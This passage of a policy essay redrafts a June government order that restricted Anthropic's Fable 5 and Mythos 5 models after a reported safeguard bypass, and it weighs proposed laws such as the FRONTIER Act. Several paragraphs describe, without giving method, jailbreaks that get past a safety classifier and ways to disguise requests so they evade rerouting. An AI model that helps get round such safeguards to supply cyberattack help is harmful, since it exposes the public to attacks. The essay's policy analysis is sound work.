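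The best law would combine the expiry dates and written conditions from the FRONTIER Act with the separability requirement and early access to a court from the AI Kill Switch Act. It would also apply the same safeguards to export controls, as the Center for American Progress suggests. The FRONTIER Act is still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from early November, describes Anthropic's bill as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

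### The June order redrafted

On 12 June officials had a report of one bypass, a fear that the same method would unlock more of Mythos's abilities, and suspicions about foreign access. A targeted order could have dealt with these concerns separately:

1. **Reason.** A bypass may let Fable 5 users get help with cyberattacks that other public tools do not provide. The department is also checking whether any Mythos 5 customer has ties to foreign military intelligence.
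2. **Fable 5.** From 8 pm tonight, Anthropic must send requests to find or exploit software flaws to Opus 4.8. If it cannot identify them reliably, it must send all programming requests there until it can.
3. **Mythos 5.** Existing partners keep access. Anthropic must give the department a list of them by Sunday, and the department may suspend a partner if it has written evidence of such ties.
4. **Other use.** Nothing else changes for users or Anthropic's staff, whatever their nationality.
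5. **Testing.** Within five days, government researchers will compare what the bypass obtains from Fable 5 with what three other public models can do.
6. **Expiry.** The order ends at 6 pm on 19 June. The department may extend it once, for up to 14 days, if it publishes a finding that the danger remains.
7. **Early end.** The limit on Fable 5 ends sooner if the comparison finds no significant added danger, or if testers fail to get past a new filter in 300 attempts using the reported method.
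8. **Stronger action.** The department may suspend all of Fable 5 for up to 14 days if testers obtain working attacks that other public tools cannot produce and rerouting requests does not stop them.
9. **Publication and review.** The department will publish the order on Monday without the details of the bypass. Anthropic or an affected customer may ask for a ruling from a federal judge within 72 hours, and the order stays in force meanwhile.

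The department may not have had the power to impose all of this in June, and it could not have guaranteed a ruling within 72 hours. It could have tried to get much the same result by requiring a licence but exempting any access that met these conditions, as it later exempted the organisations on its approved list. That would not have settled whether using a model counts as an export. A law like the FRONTIER Act would provide a much clearer basis.

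### What would have stayed online

Under the redrafted order, the nurse in Lisbon and the bank in Toronto could have kept using Fable 5 for most tasks. Anthropic's Canadian and British researchers could have kept working, and Mythos 5's partners could have kept looking for flaws in their own software.

Programmers might have lost Fable 5 for several days. Hua's study suggests that most would have managed well with Opus 4.8. Security teams would have lost more, though Fable 5 already blocked much of their work.

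If Anthropic's later tests were right, the comparison would have shown that other models could do the same things, and the limit on Fable 5 would probably have ended within a week. Anthropic would not have needed to finish its new filter first.

The rerouting would have left two risks that a full shutdown would have prevented. The Amazon researchers had already got requests past one classifier, so an attacker might have disguised a request well enough to avoid the rerouting too. Sending all programming requests to Opus 4.8 would have made this harder, but not impossible. Someone might also have found a universal jailbreak during that week, since Britain's AI Security Institute had reported progress toward one before the launch.

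The greater risk would have come from Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Under a narrower order, a front company that nobody suspected could have kept using it, whereas the actual order cut everyone off. If officials had strong evidence that one of the partners was such a company but could not tell which, they could reasonably have suspended Mythos 5 for all the partners for a week. That would have interrupted some valuable defensive work, but it would have affected a small number of known organisations and left Fable 5 available to everyone else.
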